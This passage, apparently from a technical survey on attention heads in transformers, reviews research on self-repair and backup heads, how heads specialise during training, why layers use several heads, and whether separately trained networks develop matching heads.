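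For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose the information the ablated layer gave them. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward layers also reduced the damage, because they lowered the answer's score less after the ablation than before.

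Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks with redundant parts. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the correct token's score. If a head adds 0.5 to that score but removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

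By this measure, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss of many individual heads in later layers. But the amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that the model doesn't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token.

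Some of the repair is a by-product of layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and magnifies what remains. Suppose the right token scores 10, the head supplies 0.5 of that, and the ablation magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. By a rough estimate, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

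In the name task, normalisation doesn't explain most of the backup heads' gain in importance when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation divisors at their values in the intact model, and the backup heads still gained about 80% as much importance as they did when the divisors could change.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. If a head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head lowers the score by only $0.3x$. They call this "anti-erasure", and it works much like copy suppression. In Llama-7B, they ablated one head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of these cases, one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect. The neurons that do this vary with the text.

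Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models have heads that can take over because many layers do the same kind of job, each correcting whatever error is left in the current prediction. On this account, a later head that could copy the name does not, because an earlier one already has. In support, they report that the backup name movers copy names in other texts, and also in the name task if given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. "Backup" would then describe a head's position in one task rather than a special type of head.

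### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues proved that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head as long as the model is intact. Their proof uses a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, let $b$ and $n$ be the activations of two other heads, both equal to 1, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

Head $n$ doesn't appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. Head $b$ also drops out in the intact model, where $q = 1$. The two heads have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero), so any score based on these quantities is the same for both. Once the main heads are removed, the output is $b$, and removing head $b$ as well lowers it by 1.

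Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set $S$ of main heads. It ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It measures the effect across the scores of all tokens, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability.

This also deals with groups larger than two. The damage from removing any set of heads is the sum of the interactions within all its subsets, where a single head's "interaction" is just its own effect. Subtracting the damage from removing $S$ alone cancels every term that doesn't involve the candidate head $u$. Subtracting $u$'s own effect as well leaves

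$$D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S) - D(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

In the example with three heads, let $S$ contain the first two. Every pair has an interaction of 0 and the triple has an interaction of 1. The sum is therefore 1, so one comparison reveals the backup. On GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs per batch of text, about half as many as testing each candidate with each name mover separately.

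Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking puts the eight known backup heads near the top. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking is expected to score 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
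| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

The growth depends on which heads are removed first. When the method started from sets of three other heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, it scored only 0.40. Even with a high ROC-AUC, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, twice the loss from removing the name movers alone.

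The proof shows that certain scores can fail to detect backup heads, but other measurements of the intact model can detect those in GPT-2 small. These heads already contribute a little before the ablation. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name identifies the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, but choosing this measurement requires already knowing what they do.

The evidence from other cases is weaker. In twelve tests with four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by their method. This always did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads, but in three of the models, choosing the ten by ordinary single ablations did even more damage.

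### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in during self-repair were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation only removes what they opposed. Self-repair, in their view, therefore involves no reaction to damage.

A full ablation can't test this, because it shows only the states before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these core neurons between their values for the two statements, using a dose $\lambda$. A neuron has its normal value at $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint value,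 which carries no information about the verdict, at $\lambda = 0$, and its value for the opposite statement at $\lambda = -1$.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, the constant is about −0.39 and the slope $\gamma_r$ is about −0.40. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at the midpoint and by almost nothing at full reversal. An experimenter who compared only the first two states might think the neuron was actively compensating for the intervention, when it was only lowering the margin by less.

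Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call "counterweights". The other 16 passed on the core's signal. Most of the 81 are single neurons, and the rest are mainly directions within a head's output, so these figures don't count whole heads.

The straight lines, fitted to three doses, also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But a slightly curved line predicted them better, with about a sixth of the squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the tests show the response is smooth, but not that it is linear.

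They then tested whole heads in GPT-2 small's name task, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The remaining head's response was curved, but it became linear when they also held head 10.7 at its value for the opposite prompt.

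### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe heads that are dormant and take over when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues say that the reported backup in the name task is the release of a coupling that was active all along. The disagreement is clearest for head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues use as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for two backups, including this one. However, the experiments differ in that Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover free to respond and measured total effects, not direct ones.

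Part of the conflict comes from the word "counterweight". A head with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and so does a backup. A head that adds 0.1 to the margin in the intact model and 0.2 at the midpoint has a slope of −0.1, yet it supports the right answer both times. The backups' direct contributions add up to +0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they don't oppose the answer, and "standing opposition" fits head 10.7 much better.

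A straight line is also consistent with dormancy. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, the effect of removing head $b$ is $1-q$, which rises in a straight line from zero as $q$ falls from 1 to 0. A straight line would rule out a switch, meaning a head that does nothing until the signal falls below some threshold.

Gong and colleagues' own data are evidence against the idea that backup heads turn on like a switch. They weakened the name movers in steps and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup.

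| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The increase is almost perfectly even, but it is an average over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different level, the average could still rise smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues also fit their lines to averages over prompts. A decisive test would follow one head on one prompt while weakening the name movers in very small steps. A switch would show up as a flat stretch followed by a rise.

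Strengthening the name movers' signal beyond its normal level would distinguish a dormant backup from a standing counterweight. A counterweight should then push harder against the answer, while a dormant backup should stay near zero because it has no contribution to reduce. Ahmad and colleagues tested only the normal level and below, so their results can't distinguish the two.

Later heads can also differ in which signal they respond to. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), completely removing retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, a small open model, made the backup heads contribute more. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads had almost no effect on the backup heads, but the copy-suppressing heads did respond. McDougall and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2 small, where most backup heads hardly depended on the part of the name movers'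 output that directly raises the name's score.

Both accounts are partly right on present evidence. Copy suppression is a constant opposition that ablation lifts, as Ahmad and colleagues say. The backups also seem to respond gradually, but they depend on a less direct signal and take over some of the name movers' work.

### When is a head redundant?

The name movers are dispensable in the sense used earlier, because deleting just those three heads would do little damage to performance on this task. They still contribute when present, since they supply most of the margin directly. It would be a mistake to delete the backups as well just because they passed the same test.

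Anyone claiming that a head is redundant should therefore state which other heads were present. If two heads each seem redundant, the next step is to remove both. When there are too many combinations to try, conditional co-ablation can help identify which heads to remove together.

Showing that another head substitutes for the missing one takes more evidence. The other head should contribute more after the ablation, and the ablation should do more damage when that head's output is held at its original value. The head should also perform the same operation as the missing one, such as copying a name. Without this last condition, a head that normally suppresses the missing head's output would count as a substitute, because its negative contribution shrinks when that output is gone.

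Single ablations are useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the most important heads still stand out. Single ablations are least reliable for moderately important heads and for narrow tasks like this one, where repair can be nearly complete.

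## Why do heads that start alike become different during training?

Heads in a trained layer can do very different things, even though they all have the same shape, input and training objective. Permutation symmetry limits where these differences can come from.

### Identical heads stay identical

Let $a$ and $b$ stand for all the weights of two heads in one layer, including their blocks of the output projection, and keep the rest of the network fixed. Renumbering the heads doesn't change the layer's output, so the loss satisfies $\mathcal{L}(a,b) = \mathcal{L}(b,a)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives

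$$\partial_1 \mathcal{L}(a,b) = \partial_2 \mathcal{L}(b,a)$$

where $\partial_1$ and $\partial_2$ are the gradients with respect to the first and the second head's weights. If the heads have the same weights, then $a = b$ and the two gradients are equal. A training step therefore changes both heads by the same amount, which leaves them identical before the next step, and so on until training ends.

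Heads can become different only if something distinguishes them, such as different initial weights or dropout that switches off different parts of each head. Without this, a layer that started with 12 identical heads would end with 12 identical heads. Optimisers that use past gradients don't separate identical heads, because the heads have the same past gradients. The random choice of training texts doesn't separate them either, because every head processes the same texts.

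A toy loss shows how a tiny difference grows. Let each of two heads have a single weight, $a$ or $b$, and let the loss be $(1 + ab)^2$, which is zero if the weights are 1 and −1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference and the sum of the weights change as follows:

$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = 2(1+ab)(a-b), \qquad \frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = -2(1+ab)(a+b)$$

If both weights start at 0.5, they stay equal as they shrink towards 0, and the loss never falls below 1. If they start at 0.51 and 0.50, the loss first falls from about 1.6 to about 1 as their sum shrinks. Meanwhile, their difference grows exponentially from 0.01 until the weights are close to 1 and −1 and the loss is almost zero.

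Starting from 0.50 and 0.51 instead gives −1 and 1, so the two roles swap slots. Likewise, swapping two heads' initial weights in a real layer and training on the same texts in the same order swaps the trained heads. The usual initialisation draws every head's weights from the same distribution, so both starting arrangements are equally likely, and a given role is equally likely to end up in any slot of its layer.

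A head's number is therefore arbitrary. Renumbering the heads before training changes which number each role ends up with, but leaves the set of roles the same. The symmetry doesn't show whether training from newly drawn initial weights would produce the same roles. Finding out requires comparing separate training runs.

### When do some heads become more important than others?

Michel and colleagues looked for when during training heads stop being equally important. They trained a small German-to-English translation model with six layers and eight heads per layer. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they pruned its heads in steps of 10%, in order of the gradient score.

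After the first and second epochs, the BLEU score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From about the tenth epoch, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. Michel and colleagues concluded that training determines which heads are important early, but not immediately.

The removable heads were still of some use. For a model with a score of 30, a loss of 10% to 15% is 3 to 4.5 points, far more than most of the pruning studies accepted. Early in training, the damage might also have grown steadily even if the heads differed in importance, because the gradient score may have ranked them so badly that the pruning was effectively random. Pruning in random order after each epoch would have helped to test this.

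Equal importance doesn't show that the heads were doing the same thing, either. Ten heads could each handle a different tenth of the work.

### Tracking the divergence in a small language model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues followed individual heads through training without removing them. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the model to perform as well as it does.

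Consider all the weight settings close to the current one that raise the loss by less than $t$, and let $V(t)$ be the volume they fill. The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly this volume shrinks when the tolerance $t$ is halved:

$$\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} \to 2^{-\lambda} \quad \text{as } t \to 0$$

For a single weight $x$ with loss $x^2$, the permitted interval has width $2\sqrt{t}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $x^4$, which is flatter near zero, the width is $2t^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means the weights can vary more without raising the loss much. The "refined" version varies only one head's weights, and it can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. The volume is impractical to compute for a real model, so the method moves the weights randomly near their current values and estimates the coefficient from the average rise in loss.

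Wang and colleagues applied this to a language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the heads by their curves alone produced groups that matched the types the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour: induction heads, heads that attend to the previous or the current token, and "multigram" heads, which mainly help to predict common phrases. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule ended with low coefficients, and heads that had memorised many phrases ended with high ones.

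The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablation supported this distinction, since removing that head hurt performance most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. So the two induction heads had specialised further, in different kinds of repetition.

Heads also changed roles during training. After 8,500 steps, some of the heads that would become induction and previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple phrases. One first-layer head began by predicting phrases itself, but by the end of training it seemed mainly to supply information to second-layer heads, including one that matches brackets.

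Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. Some of the divergence is also unrelated to permutation symmetry, since heads in different layers receive different inputs from the start.

### A model simple enough to solve

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a single layer whose training they could describe mathematically. Its task is to find one relevant token among noise. Each input consists of $L$ tokens, which are vectors of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal made from $F$ hidden directions $u_1, \dots, u_F$:

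$$x_{\text{relevant}} = \text{noise} + \sum_{f=1}^{F} \theta_f\, u_f$$

The directions are the same in all inputs, but the strengths $\theta_f$ vary. The layer has to output the relevant token. Each of its $H$ heads has one trainable vector $k_h$, scores every token by the dot product $k_h \cdot x$, and turns the scores into attention weights. Each head uses its weights to average the tokens, and the layer outputs the mean of these averages. It has no trainable value matrices or output projection, so heads can differ only in where they attend.

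In the simplest version, $u_1$ is always present with the same sign, while $u_2$ is equally likely to be added or subtracted. Training then has two phases:

1. All heads turn towards $u_1$ together. Their initial vectors are almost perpendicular to both hidden directions, so all of them receive nearly the same push, towards the average signal. Contributions from $u_2$ cancel in that average.
2. The heads separate along $u_2$. Some come to favour tokens that contain $+u_2$, and others tokens that contain $-u_2$.

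In a simulation with two heads and $D = 10{,}000$, the heads began to learn $u_1$ after about 1 unit of training time and separated after about 10. The separation takes longer because it has to grow from chance differences, as in the toy loss. A random initial vector of length about $\eta$ has an alignment with $u_2$ of only about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$. If this grows exponentially at rate $c$, it reaches a noticeable size after a time of roughly

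$$\tau_{\text{special}} \approx \frac{1}{c}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

The timing of the first phase doesn't depend on $D$. With $\eta = 1$, if $D$ rises from ten thousand to a million, the second phase starts only 1.5 times as late, because the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Sagitova and colleagues derive the logarithmic growth assuming small initial weights and a weak average signal. They conjecture that for large $D$ the separation becomes a sharp transition at a predictable time, and their simulations support this.

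The heads in this model start with different vectors, so the exact argument about identical heads doesn't apply. But at first they all have near-zero alignment with the hidden directions, and the random choice of training examples can help to separate them.

### The order in which heads specialise

The rate $c$ is highest for the direction whose strength varies most between inputs, so the heads separate along that direction first. They then separate along the other directions in decreasing order of variation, with a plateau in the loss before each separation. If the strengths of two directions vary equally, the heads learn both at the same time. The result for the first separation follows from the curvature of the loss, while the evidence for later ones is partly heuristic and partly numerical.

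With an ordinary softmax, a head combines several directions instead of specialising in one. In a run with three directions and eight heads, half the heads moved to the positive side of the strongest direction and half to the negative side. Each half then split along the second direction, and each quarter along the third, so the eight heads ended up with the eight combinations of signs, $\pm u_1 \pm u_2 \pm u_3$. When the random start put too many heads on one side, some crossed over later.

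Sagitova and colleagues compare this order to the one in language models, which learn to predict pairs of words before they learn longer phrases and induction. The resemblance is loose, because language models may learn word pairs first because they are simpler or more frequent, rather than because they vary most between inputs.

### Heads that cannot switch off

Softmax makes every head attend to something, even when the head is useless for the current input. Suppose two heads have opposite vectors, and one token in a five-token input is relevant. That token scores 5 with the first head and −5 with the second, while the other four tokens score 0 with both. The first head gives the relevant token 97% of its attention. The second gives it 0.2% and spreads the rest over the four irrelevant tokens. Averaged over the two heads, the relevant token receives 49% of the attention.

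Adding heads doesn't remove this problem. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if a signal and its exact opposite both occur, the error of a softmax layer stays above some positive value. Giving each head a trainable output weight doesn't help, because a head that is useless for one input may be essential for another.

They compared two alternatives. "Softmax-1" adds a constant to the denominator, so a head with low scores can produce almost no output. This has much the same effect as an attention sink with an empty value vector. "Bayes-softmax" divides by the total over all heads:

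$$A_{h\ell} = \frac{e^{s_{h\ell} + b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_{\ell'} e^{s_{h'\ell'} + b_{h'}}}$$

Here $s_{h\ell}$ is the score that head $h$ gives to token $\ell$, and $b_h$ is a trainable bias. With zero biases, the relevant token's share in the example rises from 49% to 95%, because the second head's low scores have little effect. If the signal can take only finitely many forms, a Bayes-softmax layer with one head per form can reach the lowest possible error.

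The choice between softmax and Bayes-softmax also affects how easy the heads are to interpret. Bayes-softmax heads tend to learn single directions instead of mixtures. When Sagitova and colleagues hid handwritten digits among patches of noise, each softmax head learned a blend of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct ones. So when a head has no recognisable role, the softmax may be the cause.

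### How many of the heads are spare?

Sagitova and colleagues then pruned the trained layers one head at a time and rescaled the output to compensate for the missing heads. They could remove about $H - F$ heads without much loss, leaving roughly one head per hidden direction. With eight heads and four directions, they could remove about half of the heads.

Softmax heads tend to learn different mixtures of the directions, so these spare heads need not be copies of others, but a few mixtures are apparently enough to find the relevant token. When pruning went beyond $H - F$ heads, performance fell more steeply with the two alternatives than with the ordinary softmax, as one would expect if the alternatives' heads were more specialised.

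Michel and colleagues found that pruning heads early in a translation model's training did harm in proportion to the number removed. The heads could still have been nearly identical at that stage, like those in the first phase of the single-location model, since the pruning experiment did not rescale the outputs of the remaining heads. If ten identical heads each supply a tenth of a layer's output, deleting three removes 30% of it, even though the other seven carry the same information. Repeating the early pruning with rescaled outputs would show whether the heads were copies or were already doing different work.

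### Why split a fixed width into several heads?

The single-location model takes the number of heads as given. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks what a layer gains from splitting a fixed total key width, $D_K = H d_{\text{head}}$, among several heads. Adler argues that several heads help even if each token needs to attend to only one other, whereas the usual explanation is that they can attend to several places at once.

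Suppose the layer has to store one partner for each of $m$ items, and attend to that partner whenever it appears. If $m$ is larger than the model's width $d$, the items' vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a head that looks for one item also picks up traces of others. In Adler's construction, the score of the right partner is about $d_{\text{head}}$. The interference in a head that stores $B$ pairs is about

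$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_{\text{head}} \ln m}$$

To keep the interference below the signal, $d_{\text{head}}$ must grow like $(B/d)^2 \ln m$. A single head stores all the pairs, so $B = m$. If $m/d$ heads divide the pairs equally, each stores only $d$ of them. Apart from constant factors, the total widths are

$$D_K^{\text{one head}} \sim \left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^2 \ln m, \qquad D_K^{\text{many heads}} \sim \frac{m}{d}\,\ln m$$

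For 6,144 items in a model of width 768, $m/d$ is 8, so splitting the work among eight heads cuts the required width by a factor of about eight. These formulas apply to a simplified layer that uses the highest score from any head. With a softmax, the advantage shrinks by a factor of about $\ln m$. Adler also proves that no design can work with much less width than the many-headed one. The width given for one head holds only for this type of construction, and a better-designed single head might need less.

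Trained layers behaved much as predicted. In the simplified setting, the smallest sufficient width was close to $1.19\, m \log_2 m / d$, and the best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d$. Adler then trained a complete transformer block on a retrieval task with 6,144 tokens and frozen GPT-2 token vectors. Each answer required attention to just one position. With a total key width of 256 or more, some single-head runs failed completely and the others stalled at about 81% accuracy. Blocks with several heads did better at every width and came close to perfect accuracy at 512. But eight heads were too many at a total width of 64, where each was only 8 wide.

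This explains why a division of labour pays, but not how training finds one. Adler doesn't model the course of training.

### What the capacity argument predicts about pruning

Adler suggests that layers with many removable heads have more key width than they need for the relations they use. If so, pruning should be safe until the remaining width approaches the width needed, where performance should collapse. For example, if a layer has 12 heads of width 64 and its relations need a total width of 300, five heads would be enough.

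That prediction is about what five heads could learn, not about deleting seven heads from a trained model. In Adler's construction, each head stores its own pairs, so deleting any head loses those pairs even if the layer has spare width. The argument therefore fits pruning with retraining better than pruning without it. Heads would be removable without retraining only if they stored nothing useful or if other heads stored the same pairs. Adler notes that such duplicates could reduce noise, so a redundant head may still help. The paper has no pruning experiments to test this.

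### Redundant heads in language models

These accounts explain spare heads differently. In the single-location model, a layer has spare heads because it has more heads than the task has directions, and an ordinary softmax can't switch off the heads that don't fit an input. On the capacity account, spare heads are unused capacity or backup copies. The explanations may hold for different heads in the same model, since language models contain both heads that output almost nothing and heads that can replace others.

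In the single-location model, spare heads add noise unless the layer can switch them off. But Sagitova and colleagues point out that spare heads became harmless in earlier theoretical work, where attention layers learned linear regression from examples in the prompt. Heads specialised in stages in both settings, so this behaviour seems to depend less on the details of the model than the effect of spare heads does.

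Researchers have checked little of this in full language models. The single-location results come from artificial data and handwritten digits. Adler's most realistic test used a single block, though the paper cites an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which GPT-2 models of a fixed width performed worse when trained with fewer heads. Wang and colleagues trained on real text, but their model had only two layers.

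The two theories are hard to test directly, mainly because nobody knows how many directions or relations a language model's layer has to handle. Without that number, neither theory can predict how many of the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B can be removed.

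## Do separately trained networks develop the same heads?

Two training runs that differ only in their seed usually reach about the same loss. If they also develop the same heads, a role that researchers find in one network should appear in the other. Attention patterns match closely between runs in early layers, but less closely in the middle of the network. Researchers have also averaged the weights of separately trained networks with little increase in loss, but this is weaker evidence about individual heads than it seems.

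### Why head numbers don't correspond

Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 5 in one run need not have the same role as head 5 in another. If two runs developed the same 12 heads in some layer, each in a random order, on average only one head would have the same number in both networks. Comparing heads by number would then show an average of 11 mismatches between layers that differ only in the order of their heads. A useful comparison therefore requires matching each head to its counterpart first.

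### Matching heads by their weights

Theus and colleagues match the heads of two networks, A and B, in three steps:

1. They align the residual streams. Each run ends up with its own coordinates for the stream, so even heads that do the same thing have different QK and OV matrices. The method finds the rotation $G$ that brings the weights along B's stream as close as possible to those along A's.
2. For every head $i$ in a layer of A and every head $j$ in the same layer of B, they compute a cost, which is small if the two heads have similar matrices:

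$$C_{ij} = \left\| W_{QK}^{A,i} - G\, W_{QK}^{B,j}\, G^\top \right\|^2 + \left\| W_{OV}^{A,i} - G\, W_{OV}^{B,j}\, G^\top \right\|^2$$

3. They choose the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost.

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. Changes of basis inside a head don't affect this cost.

It is tempting to replace the third step with a greedy rule that pairs the two most similar heads, then the two most similar of those left, and so on. These costs show how that can fail:

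| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| A2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The greedy rule pairs A1 with B1, a mismatch of 1, and A2 with B2, a mismatch of 2. That leaves A3 with B3, a mismatch of 9, for a total of 12. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, each with a mismatch of 3, for a total of 9. It shares no pairs with the greedy assignment. The number of possible assignments grows from six for three heads to about 479 million for 12. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for this problem, finds the best assignment without trying them all.

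The method pairs every head in one model with a head in the other, even when no real counterpart exists. For example, Baan and colleagues' place-name head had no equivalent in their second model, but the method would still have paired it with one of that model's heads. How similar the paired heads are therefore matters as much as which heads are paired.

This measure also misses part of what a head does in models with rotary position encoding. The plain product of query and key weights gives a head's scores only at distance zero, where the rotation has no effect. Two heads could have the same scores at distance zero and still attend differently to distant tokens. Li and Shen use the plain product to match heads in Pythia models, which have rotary encoding.

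### Comparing attention patterns across many seeds

The largest study of seeds, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), avoids the alignment problem by comparing where heads attend. Attention weights refer to the same tokens in every run, so they are directly comparable. Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 configurations of small language models. Two are versions of GPT-2 small, trained five times each. The other 24, trained 50 times each with different seeds, cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and with or without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.

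To measure how stable a head is, they take one run $m$ as the reference and record the head's table of attention weights, $A_h(p)$, for each of 100 prompts $p$. They compare this table with those of all the heads in the same layer of another run by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tables are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap. They average over prompts, keep the best match, and then average over the other runs $n$:

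$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \frac{1}{100} \sum_p \cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_{h'}^n(p)\big)$$

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up.

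Bali and colleagues also searched all the layers of the other run, because a head's counterpart might be in a different layer. This raised stability only slightly, as expected with more candidates to choose from. Most heads still matched best with heads at the same depth, but those in middle layers often matched with heads in neighbouring layers.

Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. It made little difference in the shallow models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity usually barely changed, so two training methods can produce equally good models whose heads differ in how well they replicate.

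Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between the size of a layer's query weights and its stability varied widely, from −0.03 to −0.84 across the eight configurations with 8 layers. The 2-layer correlations are uninformative because a correlation over two points is always 1 or −1.

### How much do the stability scores show?

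A score of 0.70 needs a point of comparison. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine similarity of these two very different heads is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

This is 0.47 for 15 tokens and 0.25 for 80, roughly the range of lengths Bali and colleagues requested for their main prompts. A stability of 0.70 is well above both values, although choosing the best of eight candidates also raises the score.

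The formula also affects another of their findings, that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. The similarity of the two unrelated heads drops from 0.68 to 0.30 over the same range, so part of the fall in stability comes from how similarity is calculated. The fall still shows that the matches are imperfect, because true counterparts with identical patterns would stay at 1.

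Weight decay could raise the similarity scores in much the same way. By shrinking the query weights, it can make attention scores smaller and attention more even, and two heads with nearly even attention look alike whatever their roles. To rule this out, one would check whether weight decay also makes heads with *different* roles more similar.

Several heads can share the same best match. In the table of costs above, B1 is the best match for both A1 and A3, and B3 is the best match for no head. If all eight heads in a layer had the same attention pattern in every run, each would have a perfect match in every other run, even though the heads would be indistinguishable. This seems to affect the results, because Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer are most alike in the early and late layers, which are also the most stable. Part of the dip in stability in the middle layers may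 therefore reflect greater variety among their heads.

Their measure also does not account for what heads write. Two heads that give nearly all their attention to the first token have a similarity close to 1, even if one occasionally copies names and the other occasionally closes brackets.

### Stable streams and important heads

Bali and colleagues suggest that training runs with different heads still produce similar outputs because the residual stream is more stable between runs than the heads that write to it. They measured this with centred kernel alignment, which calculates how similar the stream's vectors for different inputs are to one another within each network, then compares the two networks' tables of similarities. Rotating the stream doesn't change the result. The stream scored higher than the heads in all the configurations.

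The suggestion is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to the same total. But the two scores come from different methods, so a stream at 0.9 and heads at 0.7 would not show that the stream is 0.2 more stable. Comparing the heads' outputs by the same method as the stream would be fairer.

Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter. They zeroed each head's output in the reference run and, within each layer, correlated the rise in perplexity with the head's stability. The correlations were mostly small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in deeper layers. They conclude that unstable heads grow more important with depth, and that the most critical heads may be the hardest to replicate.

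That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so small correlations could easily be due to chance. Ablating one head at a time also underestimates the importance of heads that have backups.

### Previous-token heads in Pythia models

Pythia's developers released nine additional seeds for several model sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can follow how particular kinds of head develop. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters to study previous-token heads. He measured each head's average attention from each token to the one before it in ten English stories, then tracked the highest value in each network over training.

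This value rose at nearly the same point in every run, around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and was steeper, and the final value was higher.

The location of the heads varied more. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

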